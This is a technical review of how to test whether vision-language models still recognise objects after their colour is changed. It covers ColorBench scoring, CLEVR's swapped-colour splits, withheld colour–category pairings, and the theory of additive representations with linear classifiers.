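GPT-4o's 46.2% comes from questions about how many objects there are and where they are, so it is not the share of objects the model still recognises after a colour change. *Cambrian-1* (Tong, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2,638 questions, which make up CV-Bench. In 788 of them, the model is asked how many objects of some kind are in the picture, in 650 where one object is relative to another, in 600 which object is closer to the camera, and in 600 which is closer to a third object. All of them take the objects' categories for granted. The counting questions come closest to testing category, because a model has to recognise the chairs in a room to count them, even if they are now green. For the other three kinds of question, Tong and colleagues drew boxes around objects to avoid ambiguity, so a model might locate the right object from its box without recognising it.

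Three of the nine edits recolour something unrelated and leave the object the question asks about unchanged. A model gets no credit for a photograph if it counts the chairs correctly when they turn green but miscounts them when the wall turns green.

Mistakes that have nothing to do with colour also lower the score. *SpatialThinker* (2025) lists results for the full CV-Bench, with its ordinary colours. GPT-4o got only 65.9% of the counting questions right, compared with 78% to 88% for the other types, and GPT-5 got 68.3% of the counting questions right. If ColorBench had used only counting questions of this difficulty, a version of GPT-4o that ignored colour would have scored about 66%.

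Step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4o's score by 23.7 points, which surprised Liang and colleagues because only the colours differ between versions of a photograph. They suggest that reasoning makes the model more confident in correct answers. Reasoning may instead help the model answer the original question, for instance by counting the chairs one at a time. The all-correct score cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a model that miscounts the chairs in the original photograph gets zero even if it gives the same answer for every version.

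The rule also makes small error rates look large. If a model is right about 95% of pictures and its errors are independent, its chance of getting all ten right is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

Under the same assumption, GPT-4o's 46.2% corresponds to about 93% per picture and InternVL2.5-78B's 86.2% to about 98.5%, so the gap between the two models shrinks from 40 points to about six.

Real errors are not independent, though, because all ten pictures have the same question and layout. If a table hides half of one chair, a model will probably miscount the chairs in every colour. GPT-4o's published results suggest that errors cluster this way. It averaged about 79% on the full CV-Bench, and with independent errors, that accuracy would give an all-correct score of only about 10%. Its actual all-correct score is higher, which may be partly due to which photographs ColorBench kept, but errors that recur on the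 same photographs probably explain much of the difference.

Without assuming independence, a score of 46.2% fits a wide range of accuracies per picture. If GPT-4o got all ten versions wrong whenever it made a mistake, its accuracy per picture was also 46.2%. If it got only one version wrong each time, its accuracy was 94.6%. The all-correct score is useful when a single failure matters, but a tester who wants to measure the effect of colour should also publish the accuracy on the originals and on each edit. Scores based on different numbers of versions can't be compared directly. The invented model's 62% over four pictures would almost certainly be lower over ten.

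### How the model gives its answer

ColorBench's standard prompt requires the model to answer with only the letter of the correct option. This makes scoring easy, but the result depends on which options are listed. As in the CLIP example, removing "blueberry" can turn a failure into a success. The options should therefore include at least one object that usually has the new colour and one that looks similar apart from colour. Tong and colleagues did something similar for counting, where the options might be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 when the correct answer is 4.

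Multiple choice also allows lucky guesses, which lower the retention rate. A model guessing at random among four options has a 25% chance of being right about the red strawberry and, if it is, still only a 25% chance of being right about the blue one. Shuffling the options separately for each picture prevents a model that favours the letter A from appearing consistent.

Free naming ("What object is this?") avoids the influence of a list of possible answers, but someone has to decide which answers count. For a strawberry recoloured blue, "strawberry" and "blue strawberry" are correct and "blueberry" is wrong. "Blue fruit" is true but doesn't specify which fruit, so the tester should compare it with the model's answer for the red picture. If that answer was also "fruit", the model never gave the specific name, and the object doesn't belong in the retention calculation. If it was "strawberry",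 the recolouring has made the model's answer less specific.

The fairest way to score a broader but true name, such as "fruit" for a strawberry, is to count it separately. Suppose a model correctly names 90 objects in their usual colours. When the same objects are blue, it gives the same name to 70, a broader but true name to 12, and the name of a different category to 8. Retention is 78% if the broader names count as losses and 91% if they count as successes, and a reader should see both figures. A follow-up question ("What kind of fruit?") would settle many of the 12. Answers like "a toy strawberry" also need their own group, because the model has recognised what the object looks like but classified it as an imitation. Scorers should see the answers with the colour words removed, so that they don't judge "blue strawberry" more harshly than "red strawberry".

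The tester can also ask the same question in more than one format. *ColorBlindnessEval* (Ling, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), for example, tested nine VLMs with both yes/no and open-ended questions about numbers hidden in patterns of coloured dots. If a model says yes when asked whether a blue strawberry is a strawberry, but calls it a blueberry when asked what it is, the word "strawberry" in the first question may have prompted the yes.

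Rating scales can pick up weaker effects. The tester might ask how well "strawberry" fits the picture on a scale from 1 to 7. A drop from 7 to 5 is hard to interpret alone, because no set rating marks the point where an object stops being a strawberry. Comparing it with the rating for a foil, such as a red tomato, makes it clearer. If the blue strawberry gets 5 and the tomato gets 2, the model still separates them well, but if both get 5, it doesn't. Ratings are also useful for a nonce word such as "dax", whose meaning may be uncertain, because a yes-or-no answer could hide that uncertainty.

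Token probabilities provide similar detail without asking the model to rate anything. A generative VLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the tester can compare "yes" with "no" directly. If "yes" falls from 99% for the red strawberry to 70% for the blue one, the answer is the same but the odds have dropped from 99:1 to about 2:1. In free naming, a long name may consist of several tokens whose probabilities have to be multiplied, which tends to put long names at a disadvantage. Some commercial systems don't reveal these probabilities. If the model reasons in writing before answering, the probability of its final "yes" depends on that reasoning as well as on the picture.

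### Checking that the model sees the new colour

A model may also keep the label because it has not detected the new colour. The tester should therefore ask what colour the object is, in a separate conversation because asking about colour first might change how the model names the object.

In *Color Names in Vision-Language Models*, Gomez-Villa, Hernández-Cámara and colleagues (2025) tested how well VLMs name colours, which indicates how far a tester can trust their answers. They showed plain squares of colour to six VLMs with seven to nine billion parameters each and asked them to name the colour. On 111 strong, typical colours, the VLMs agreed with human names 83% to 100% of the time. On the full set of 330, which includes duller and in-between colours, they agreed with two computer models of human colour naming 64% to 83% of the time.

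The edit that keeps a strawberry's brightness constant turns it dark teal, an in-between colour of the sort that models name less reliably. This is an argument for recolouring objects in a strong, typical blue instead. A tester who needs constant brightness should accept "teal", "blue-green", "dark cyan" or even "green" as evidence that the model noticed the change, because the aim is to rule out "red".

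In their main experiment, Gomez-Villa and colleagues used 957 colours and collected 100 answers for each. The models shared 21 colour terms, which made up about two thirds of their answers, but otherwise their vocabularies differed. GLM4.1V called a wide range of blues simply "blue", while Qwen2.5 distinguished "light blue" from "dark blue". The models also differed in how consistently they answered. For 24 colour names, GLM4.1V gave at least one square that name all 100 times, while Qwen2.5 did so for only two names. A single answer is therefore weak evidence of what a model sees, so the tester should ask several times.

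The check also has to use the recoloured object rather than a square of the same colour. Gomez-Villa and colleagues rendered cubes, mugs, sofas and other objects in all 957 colours and found that the wording of the answers depended on the object. InternVL3 added words like "light" or "dark" in about 54% of its answers about sofas but only 6.4% of those about cubes. Its answers about cubes weren't necessarily wrong, since "blue" is a correct name for something light blue. The listed objects had no strong typical colour, so the result doesn't show whether a model might call a blue strawberry red.

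A wrong colour name doesn't prove that the model failed to see the change. When the same study paired one vision encoder with language models of four sizes, the 21 shared colour terms made up 73% of answers for the smallest, 60% for the 8-billion-parameter version and 79% for the largest. Some naming errors may therefore come from the choice of words. Showing the red and blue strawberries side by side and asking whether they are the same colour avoids most of this problem.

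The retention rate can then be split by whether the model gave the correct colour. Suppose that, of the 90 objects the invented model accepted in their usual colours, it gives the correct colour of the blue version for 60 and the old colour for the other 30. It keeps the label for 46 of the 60 (77%) and 29 of the 30 (97%). The overall retention rate is still 83%, but that overstates how often the model keeps the label when it gives the new colour.

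## Testing categories learned with some colours withheld

To test a category in a colour that is new for it, researchers can teach the model a set of categories themselves and withhold some pairings of colour and category. A small grid shows the design:

| | Cup | Bowl | Jug | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | train | train | test | test |
| Blue | test | train | train | test |
| Green | test | test | train | train |
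| Yellow | train | test | test | train |

Every colour and every category appears in training, but some combinations appear only in the test. For example, the model first sees a red jug in the test, when it has to name the object.

The grid has four colours and four categories, so the number of values per property, *n*, is 4. Training shows each colour on two categories and each category in two colours, so the number of pairings seen per value, *k*, is 2. Training therefore covers *n* × *k* = 8 of the 16 cells and leaves *n* × (*n* − *k*) = 8 for the test.

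*k* determines how well a model can do in training using colour alone. If *k* were 1, all cups might be red and all red things cups, and a model that ignored shape could name every training picture correctly. With *k* at 2, the same model could only narrow a red object down to a cup or a bowl, so it would be right about half the time. It would score 0% on the withheld pairings, because it would never call a red object a jug. Random guessing among the four names would score 25%, so a score well below that is a sign that colour is leading the model to the wrong answer.

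The test should also include new pictures of the training pairings, such as red cups. Without them, a tester can't tell whether a low score comes from the new pairings or from pictures that are hard in general.

### Badly chosen cells and leaks

Two grids with the same *n* and *k* can differ in difficulty. Suppose red and blue appear only on cups and bowls, while green and yellow appear only on jugs and vases. Four of the six pairs of categories then have no colour in common, so the model can, for example, tell a cup from a jug or a vase by colour without using shape. In the grid above, only two of the six pairs share no colour (cup and jug, bowl and vase).

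Some pairings are also easier than others before any further training. In their colour–shape grid, Pearson and colleagues withheld one group of pairings for validation and another for the final test. CLIP, with only its ordinary pretraining, correctly labelled 68% of the validation pictures and 87% of the test pictures. A tester who used only one of these groups could mistake how hard or easy its pairings are for how well the model generalises. One remedy is to train a second model with the training and test pairings swapped. Each pairing is then new to only one of the models, and the tester can compare their answers on the same pictures.

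Withheld pairings can also leak into training. A red jug might stand in the background of a picture of a cup, or a yellow jug might look orange-red under a warm lamp. A training question about whether there is a red jug introduces the pairing in words, even if no picture shows one. If the tester trains several models and keeps the one that scores best on the withheld pairings, that score will be too high because it was used to choose the model.

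### CLEVR's swapped colours

*CLEVR* (Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues, 2016), a dataset built to diagnose what question-answering models can do, includes an early and influential test of this kind. The dataset has 100,000 rendered scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in eight colours, with about a million questions. To test new combinations, the researchers made two further versions. In Condition A, cubes are grey, blue, brown or yellow, and cylinders are red, green, purple or cyan. In Condition B, cubes and cylinders swap colours. Spheres come in all eight colours in both conditions.

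Johnson and colleagues trained several models on Condition A and tested them on Conditions A and B. The model that did best on questions about an object's properties answered 85% of colour questions about cubes and cylinders correctly in Condition A, but only 51% in Condition B. Its accuracy on the colour of spheres hardly changed, so the new pairings of shape and colour probably caused the drop. Its accuracy on whether a cube or cylinder was metal or rubber fell less, from 90% to 81%, and the other models showed no drop on this question.

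The fall from 85% to 51% doesn't directly measure whether a model keeps the category. If a model is shown a red cube and answers "blue", the shape may have influenced its answer about colour, and it could still identify the object as a cube. Questions about shape are more relevant, but the 2016 study gives no separate results for them.

In a follow-up the next year, *Inferring and Executing Programs for Visual Reasoning*, Johnson, Hariharan and colleagues (2017) introduced a model that converts each question into a series of small operations. Its accuracy over all questions fell from 96.6% in Condition A to 73.7% in Condition B. On questions about shape or colour, it did no better in Condition B than one of the older models. This didn't surprise the researchers, who point out that if a model never sees a red cube, its training doesn't require it to learn that "red" refers to the colour and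 not the shape.

Mascharka, Tran and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency by Design*, finally measured shape and colour separately. Their model answers a question by highlighting parts of the picture step by step, for example first the cubes and then the brown things. These are the shares of objects whose shape or colour it identified correctly:

| | Shape: Condition A pairings | Shape: Condition B pairings | Colour: Condition A pairings | Colour: Condition B pairings |
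|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 90% | 22% | 91% | 84% |
| After further training on B | 77% | 81% | 90% | 86% |

After training on Condition A alone, the model could identify colours on almost any shape, but it identified shapes in new colours only 22% of the time. Guessing among three shapes would give roughly 33%, which suggests that colour was misleading the model. When searching one picture for cubes, it found the grey and blue ones, missed a cyan one, and partly highlighted a brown cylinder. When searching for brown things, it found both a brown sphere and a brown cylinder, although its training had included no brown cylinders.

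This is the clearest case in the CLEVR studies of a model losing an object's category when its colour changes. *Explainable and Explicit Visual Reasoning over Scene Graphs* (2018) reports the same confusion in another model, whose errors included judging whether an object was a cube or a cylinder by its colour. When the researchers replaced that model's visual judgements with correct object labels, it answered every question correctly, so the errors came from recognising the objects rather than from the reasoning that followed.

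The choice of which shape-colour combinations to withhold probably made these failures more likely. In Condition A, colour separates cubes from cylinders perfectly. A model has to use shape to recognise spheres, which come in every colour, but it can treat any other red object as a cylinder without making a mistake in training. Because Mascharka and colleagues trained their model on data where colour was a reliable shortcut, their result doesn't show that it couldn't learn to separate shape from colour.

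More training on the swapped colours fixed much of the problem. In the 2017 study, the model learned the new pairings from about 10,000 questions on 1,000 Condition B images. But after 30,000 questions, its accuracy on the original Condition A had fallen from 96.6% to 76.1%. Mascharka and colleagues used the same number of questions and got 96.3% on Condition B while keeping 96.9% on Condition A. These scores help judge how quickly a model learns, but they no longer test it on new pairings.

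Other models improved without this extra training. A model in *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) scored 97.4% on Condition A and 83.5% on Condition B. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of multimodal tests, concludes that later methods reduced the failures on CLEVR's split but didn't eliminate them. Overall scores like these combine questions about shape with questions about counting, position and other properties, so they are weak evidence of how often a model kept the category.

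### More pictures or more pairings

CLEVR's split removes eight of the 24 colour–shape pairings at once, which makes it hard to see how the amount and variety of training data affect the result. Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, withheld one pairing at a time. (VQA is visual question answering, and systematicity is a type of compositional generalisation.) They made 29 training sets, each without one pairing:

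| Properties combined | Possible pairings | Examples of withheld pairings |
|---|---|---|
| Size and material | 4 | Large rubber, small metal |
| Material and shape, or size and shape | 6 | Rubber cylinder, small cube |
| Material and colour, or size and colour | 16 | Rubber cyan, large grey |
| Colour and shape | 24 | Cyan cylinder, brown sphere |

The other three colour–shape pairings were red cylinder, grey cube and purple sphere. For each of the 29, the researchers removed every picture and question that contained the withheld pairing. CLEVR's original split had changed only the pictures, so a training question could still mention a red cube.

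That kind of leak might lower a model's score. In Condition A, the correct answer to "Are there any red cubes?" is always no, so a model could learn to answer no whatever the picture shows. Pearson and colleagues suspect that something similar affected an earlier study of CLIP that included incorrect captions in training. Some of those captions were the correct answers in the test, and CLIP may have learned during training to avoid them.

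Berlot-Attwell and colleagues mainly tested LXMERT, a model that processes pictures and text together. They used a pretrained version and one they trained from scratch. They define the systematicity gap as accuracy on questions about the withheld pairing minus accuracy on questions about familiar pairings. For example, a model with 80% accuracy on the withheld pairing and 95% on familiar pairings has a gap of −15 percentage points.

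The researchers increased the training data from 25,000 examples to 560,000. Accuracy generally rose, but the gap didn't close. Averaged over all 29 pairings, the drop in accuracy levelled off at 5 to 6 points on questions about full scenes and was 6 to 8 points on simpler questions about a single object.

The number of possible pairings mattered more. When two properties could combine in only six ways, the drop settled between 7 and 14 points. When they could combine in 16 or 24 ways, the drop was usually close to zero. Every pair of properties that included colour was in this second group.

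Part of the reason may be how often each value appeared without the other. If rubber cylinders are missing from training, every cylinder is metal, so *k* is 1 for cylinders and the training data don't distinguish "cylinder" from "metal cylinder". If red cylinders are missing, cylinders still appear in seven other colours. This can't fully explain the results, because withholding large grey objects leaves only small grey objects in training, yet pairings of size and colour typically showed little or no gap.

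Colour might also be easier to separate from other properties than material is. To check, the researchers used only colour and shape and trained models on 4, 8, 16 or 24 pairings of the two. The gap was larger when there were fewer pairings. This is the most useful result here because it concerns colour and category directly, without comparing different properties. It suggests that a tester who wants a model to recognise cups in any colour should show it cups in more colours before adding more pictures of red ones.

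One limitation of the study is that LXMERT, even when the researchers trained it from scratch, relies on a separately pretrained object detector that may have seen the withheld pairings. The simpler questions, such as whether any rubber cylinders are visible, are also easy to pass. The correct answer is "no" for three pictures out of four, so a model that always answers "no" gets 75%. It therefore isn't very impressive that over 93% of the models and pairings tested beat that score with enough training data.

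### CLIP, ViLT and a diffusion classifier

The single-object test by Pearson and colleagues is more direct, because the model only has to label one object. The researchers tested CLIP, ViLT and Diffusion Classifier, which uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to label pictures. Diffusion Classifier adds random noise to the picture and has the generator predict that noise once for each possible caption. It then takes the label from the caption that gave the most accurate prediction.

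These are the results on new pictures of single objects, before and after the models' further training on some of the pairings:

| Model | Training pairings: before | Training pairings: after | Withheld pairings: before | Withheld pairings: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 81% | 96% | 87% | 91% |
| ViLT | 50% | 95% | 45% | 77% |
| Diffusion Classifier | 41% | 97% | 60% | 99% |

Diffusion Classifier did at least as well on the withheld pairings as on those it had trained on. CLIP did slightly worse on the withheld pairings, but its score had a standard deviation of 6.5 points across three training runs, so the difference may be due to chance. Only ViLT did clearly worse, scoring 18 points lower on the withheld pairings and only 64% on the smaller validation group of withheld pairings.

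ViLT got the shape right in at least 77% of the pictures, and probably more, because some of its wrong labels still had the right shape. CLIP got the shape right in at least 91%. Both figures are much higher than the 22% in Mascharka and colleagues' test, although the models, the pretraining and the choice of withheld combinations of shape and colour were all different.

ViLT's accuracy on the withheld pairings also rose by 32 points after training on other pairings. It must have learned something that carried over, though part of this may have been how to match rendered shapes to the wording of the labels.

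The models ranked differently when the picture contained two objects. In the easier version, the model chose from three labels, all withheld pairings, only one of which matched an object in the picture. ViLT got 99%, CLIP 80% and Diffusion Classifier 73%. The harder version had five labels, two of which swapped the objects' colours. For a picture of a yellow cube and a cyan cone, for example, the labels could include "yellow cone" and "cyan cube". ViLT fell to 83% and Diffusion Classifier stayed at 73%, but CLIP fell to 23%, compared with 20% for guessing.

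CLIP's 23% is not good evidence that it loses the category when an object has a new colour, because the same kind of further training left it with 91% on single objects. The harder test also requires attribute binding, and a model that picks "yellow cone" may have recognised both shapes and both colours. Binding may not fully explain the low score, though, because CLIP got 75% on training pairings in the same five-label format. Pearson and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting, meaning CLIP had adapted too closely to its training examples.

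Their third test withheld spatial arrangements, such as a cube to the left of a sphere. All three models did poorly when the options included reversed arrangements, scoring between 26% and 38% where guessing would give 20%. This test did not include colour as a property, so its results have no direct bearing on recolouring.

### When pretraining may already include the pairing

Withholding a colour-object pairing from further training doesn't remove it from the pretraining data, and it is difficult to find out whether it was there. Searching captions for "blue" and "strawberry" would wrongly return "strawberries on a blue plate" and miss a strawberry dyed blue in a photograph captioned "birthday cake". Training a model from scratch, as in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, avoids this problem, but the result applies to a much smaller model than the ones people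 use.

Another approach is to create images that are unlikely to be in the training data. Abbasi and colleagues (2024) did this with ImageNet-AO, a set of generated images that pair objects with unusual attributes. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) write in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* that this work found CLIP's training method encourages the model to represent attributes and objects separately, which helps it with new pairs. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) note in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* that the benchmark had to use synthetic images to get new pairs. As with generative recolouring, an image generator may change more than the requested attribute. A score that combines many kinds of attribute also doesn't show how well CLIP handles colour.

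Kempf and colleagues instead controlled the training data. They trained their own CLIP models on photographs and other image styles, such as clip art, paintings and sketches, but withheld some pairings of category and style. For example, a model might be trained on photographs of cats and dogs but sketches only of cats, then tested on a sketch of a dog. Style is a bigger change than colour, because a sketch can remove texture and alter the outline, but the grid of pairings works in the same way.

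These are the results for sketches of the withheld categories:

| Training data | Accuracy on the withheld sketches |
|---|---|
| Almost only photographs | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of other categories | 19.2% |
| Photographs and several other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| Photographs, several other styles and sketches of other categories | 28.1% |
| The same, with sketches of the tested categories added | 44.3% |

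Training on the categories in more styles helped considerably, as training on more colour–shape pairings had helped LXMERT. But models that hadn't been trained on sketches of the tested categories still scored about 16 points lower than models that had. Adding sketches of other categories slightly lowered accuracy, even though it exposed the model to the sketch style.

The researchers suspected that the model had learned to classify any sketch as one of the categories it had already seen as sketches. They replaced those training sketches with sketches of categories that were never among the possible answers. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% with few styles in training, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with many. This fits their suspicion, since the possible answers no longer included categories the model had seen as sketches.

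The same thing could happen with colour. A model that has seen blue cups and blue bowls, but no blue jugs, may learn that anything blue is a cup or a bowl. A tester can check for this by teaching the colour on objects that won't be possible answers, such as blue hammers and chairs. If the model then recognises blue jugs more often, at least some of its earlier failures came from linking blue to cups and bowls, and it may have had little trouble seeing the jug's shape.

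Wiedemer and colleagues studied existing CLIP models and searched the models' training data for combinations of objects. They used 945 nouns and counted an object as present in a training example only if the caption named it and an image-tagging model also found it in the picture. They then selected test examples whose objects had each appeared in training but never all together.

The share of examples that counted as new combinations depended heavily on where the researchers looked for the objects. It was 17% to 44% when CLIP had to find a picture from its caption, and 89% to 98% when it had to find a caption from a picture. The researchers explain that pictures often contain background objects that their captions leave out. Calling a picture "unseen" is therefore a weaker claim than it seems, because the picture can count as a new combination just because there is a lamp in the background.

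In each test, CLIP passed if the correct match was among its top ten results. It did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for pictures, and slightly worse when searching for captions. Its success also rose with the number of times the individual objects had appeared in training. To combine these counts, the researchers used the geometric mean, which for two objects is

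√(*f*₁ × *f*₂)

where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of training examples that contain each object. If one object appears in a million examples and the other in 100, their ordinary average is about 500,000, but their geometric mean is only 10,000. The rarer object therefore limits the expected performance, even when the other is very common.

These combinations pair objects with other objects, not with colours. A strawberry beside a fork may be a new combination, but the strawberry can still be red and look like every other strawberry in the training data. Wiedemer and colleagues think the pattern may extend to attributes of single objects, but they haven't tested this. If it does, CLIP's accuracy on blue strawberries would depend on how often strawberries and blue things each appeared in its training data, even if blue strawberries never did.

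## Why a learned category does or does not carry over to a new colour

Diffusion Classifier named almost every withheld pairing correctly, while Mascharka and colleagues' model did worse than chance on shapes in new colours. Differences like this depend partly on how a model represents colour and category, and partly on the rule it learns for turning that representation into a name. A small mathematical model makes the two easier to examine separately.

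### Adding a colour to a category

In an additive representation, the vector *z* that a model computes for a coloured object is the sum of a vector *u* for its colour and a vector *v* for its category:

*z*(blue cup) = *u*(blue) + *v*(cup)

Red, blue and green cups then all contain the same cup vector. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* takes this definition from *Linear Spaces of Meanings* (2023), which also gives a way to estimate the parts. To estimate an object's vector, the 2023 paper averages the vectors for captions that combine the object with different attributes.

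A representation could instead give every pairing its own unrelated vector, in which case seeing any number of red cups would reveal nothing about blue ones. In an additive representation, three pairings are enough to work out the fourth:

blue cup = red cup + blue bowl − red bowl

The red and bowl vectors cancel out, leaving blue plus cup. But the model also needs a rule that maps this vector to the right name.

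### When a linear rule keeps the category

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the vector by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose it answers "cup" if this score is above zero and "bowl" if it is below. Because the vector is a sum, recolouring a cup changes its score by an amount that depends only on the two colours:

score(blue cup) = score(red cup) + *w* · (*u*(blue) − *u*(red))

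Here *w* is the list of weights. The red cup's score is its margin, or how far it is from being called a bowl. The blue cup keeps the label "cup" as long as the new colour doesn't move the score towards "bowl" by more than that margin.

As an invented example, let cup be (1, 0), bowl (−1, 0), red (0.2, 1) and blue (−1.3, −1). The table compares two sets of weights.

| Object | Vector | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, −0.75) |
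|---|---|---|---|
| Red cup | (1.2, 1) | 1.2 | 0.45 |
| Red bowl | (−0.8, 1) | −0.8 | −1.55 |
| Blue bowl | (−2.3, −1) | −2.3 | −1.55 |
| Blue cup | (−0.3, −1) | −0.3 | 0.45 |

The first classifier uses only the first coordinate. It classifies the red cup and both bowls correctly but labels the blue cup a bowl, because changing red to blue lowers the score by 1.5 and the red cup's margin is only 1.2. With the second set of weights, red and blue both contribute −0.55, so colour does not affect the score and all four answers are right.

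### Which rule training finds

If the blue cup is the withheld pairing, both classifiers classify all the training data correctly, and which one the model ends up with depends on the training method. The usual method is gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a measure of error. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) relies on a known result about this method: for a linear classifier with a standard error measure, the weights gradually approach the rule that leaves the widest gap between the categories.

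In the example, the first coordinate alone leaves a gap of 2 between the red cup and the red bowl, while the weights (1, −0.75) leave a gap of only 1.6. Training therefore favours the first coordinate, which fails on the blue cup. The blue bowl does not change this, because it is already further from the cups than the red bowl is.

Repeating the calculation for each possible withheld pairing, and placing the threshold in the middle of the gap, gives the following results:

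| Withheld pairing | Weights that training approaches | Threshold for "cup" | Score of withheld object | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue cup | (1, 0) | 0.2 | −0.3 | Bowl (wrong) |
| Red bowl | (1, 0) | −1.3 | −0.8 | Cup (wrong) |
| Blue bowl | (1, −0.75) | −0.55 | −1.55 | Bowl (right) |
| Red cup | (1, −0.75) | −0.55 | 0.45 | Cup (right) |

The four vectors are the same in every row, so a perfectly additive representation can pass or fail depending on which pairing the tester withholds. A single test on the blue bowl would make this model look better than it is.

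Uselis and colleagues worked out when the choice of training pairings does not matter. They consider two properties with two values each, such as two colours and two categories, and a classifier trained on any three of the four pairings. The classifier must label the fourth pairing correctly and give the same probabilities whichever three it was trained on. They prove that this is possible if and only if the representation is additive and the difference between the two colours is at right angles to the difference between the two categories.

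The example fails the right-angle condition. Going from red to blue adds (−1.5, −2), going from bowl to cup adds (2, 0), and the cosine between these differences is −0.6 instead of 0. If blue were (0.2, −1.5), the two colours would be just as far apart, but the differences would be at right angles and the first coordinate would classify all four objects correctly.

A model can keep the right label without producing identical probabilities, a strict requirement that the researchers call an idealisation. In the first row of the table, blue could push the score as much as 1 point towards "bowl" before the cup lost its label, so a colour difference that is only roughly at right angles would often be good enough.

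### Memorised pairings and colour shortcuts

Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, studied models that learn a linear rule on top of a fixed representation and can also memorise particular pairings. Such a model's score for a familiar red cup is the sum of a value for red, a value for cup and a value for the pairing. A blue cup that never appeared in training has no pairing value, so the model can only add its values for blue and cup.

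This causes errors when the model's output in training relied partly on the pairing value. In one of Lippl and Stachenfeld's examples, the model had to add two numbers that each stood for a component. It was perfect in training, but its answers for new pairs were only two thirds of the correct size, which they call a memorisation leak. In a category test with a threshold of zero, shrinking every score by a third wouldn't change any labels by itself, but the smaller margin would make it easier for a new colour to change them.

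The other failure they describe is reliance on a shortcut. In a task with three components, one component alone predicted two thirds of the training answers but predicted the test answers poorly. Many models relied on it, memorised the remaining training cases and got every test item wrong. When the same component predicted only nine sixteenths of the training answers, far more models succeeded. Deep networks trained on image versions of the task also scored below chance in the first case and above chance in the second. Colour could be this kind of shortcut for category, as it probably was in CLEVR's Condition A.

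### How varied pairings change the representation

The theory so far takes the representation as given. In the earlier *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh studied how it develops in training. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, from scratch to name two properties of each picture, such as a handwritten digit and its colour. They saved the version of each network that did best on the pairings withheld from training, which inflates the scores but makes the failures more convincing.

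With three values per property and two pairings per value, the networks were almost perfect on familiar pairings, but their accuracy was about 78 points lower on digits in withheld colours. This put their accuracy below the 33% expected from guessing, so colour was probably misleading the networks.

Training on more pictures of the same pairings helped little. The researchers increased the training set from 7,500 pictures to 30,000 for some datasets and up to 120,000 for others, but accuracy on withheld pairings remained 60 to 80 points below accuracy on familiar ones. This test was harsh because each value appeared in only one pairing, so a model could identify every training digit by colour alone. Stronger evidence is that extra pictures also didn't help with photographs of real objects when each value appeared in two pairings.

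Training on more varied pairings of digit and colour greatly improved accuracy on pairings withheld from training. With ten digits, ten colours and 60,000 training pictures, the network scored 66.0% when it had seen each digit in four colours and 95.1% when it had seen each in eight. A vision transformer, a different type of network, improved from 71.0% to 94.5%. These figures are averages of digit and colour accuracy, so they don't show how much of the improvement was in recognising the digit.

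To see what had changed inside the networks, the researchers measured how closely each picture's vector matched the sum of one vector per property. Their measure, *R*², is 1 for a perfect match. They also trained new classifiers on pictures of all the pairings, to check whether the network's vectors contained the two properties at all. They describe three phases:

| Share of pairings in training | Can a new classifier read the properties? | Are the vectors additive? | Accuracy on withheld pairings |
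|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Poorly (under 80%) | No | Near chance |
| 25% to 75% | Almost perfectly | Partly | 60% to 80% |
| Over 75% | Almost perfectly | Strongly (*R*² above 0.8) | Above 90% on most datasets |

In the middle phase, the network's own classifiers often get a withheld pairing wrong even though a better classifier could get it right from the same vectors. The same was true of the blue cup, which the weights (1, −0.75) would have classified correctly. The last phase is consistent with additive vectors helping a category carry over, but it doesn't prove that they do, because seeing more pairings could improve additivity and accuracy independently.

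### Why two pairings can be enough

The same study proves that if the vectors are exactly additive, training on two pairings per value can be enough to learn a linear classifier that is correct on every unseen pairing. The theorem covers two properties with *n* values each, which leaves *n*(*n* − 2) unseen pairings, and it has three further conditions. The *n* colour vectors and *n* category vectors must together span 2*n* − 1 dimensions, or seven for four colours and four categories. The training pairings must form a closed ring, as they did in the grid of cups, bowls, jugs and vases. Every pairing must have the same number of pictures, with other features, such as position, varying evenly.

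The proof averages the pictures of each training pairing, which gives 2*n* equations of the form "colour plus category equals this vector". Solving them recovers the separate vectors, and adding these together gives every missing pairing. In the earlier grid, for example, the unseen red jug equals red bowl plus blue jug minus blue bowl. (The proof treats all 2*n* equations as independent, though one is redundant. The result survives because the proof also fixes the average colour vector and the average category vector at zero.)

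This shows that the training pictures contain enough information to calculate a good classifier, but not that ordinary training would produce it. The blue cup example suggests that it may not. The theorem doesn't cover that example, however, because two colours and two categories would need three dimensions and the example has only two. The researchers acknowledge that the dimension condition can also fail in real models when a property has many values.

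### How additive CLIP and DINO are

The researchers then applied the proof's method to CLIP and to DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions. If these models' vectors were exactly additive, two pairings per value would have given perfect scores. On every dataset, the best model scored above 90% on at least one property, but scores on other properties were lower. CLIP was strongest on colour, and DINOv2 on shape, size and orientation. On the photographs of real objects, every model was almost perfect at naming colours in new pairings but worse at naming shapes, which is the ability that matters here.

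Training on more pairings of shape and colour also helped with these pretrained models. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the models' vectors for abstract shapes in 14 colours. With a quarter of the pairings in training, the classifiers scored 61% on CLIP's vectors and 68% on DINOv2's. With 93% of the pairings, they scored 76% and 86%. Small neural networks trained on the larger share scored 84% and 95%, so the vectors contained some information that a linear classifier could not use.

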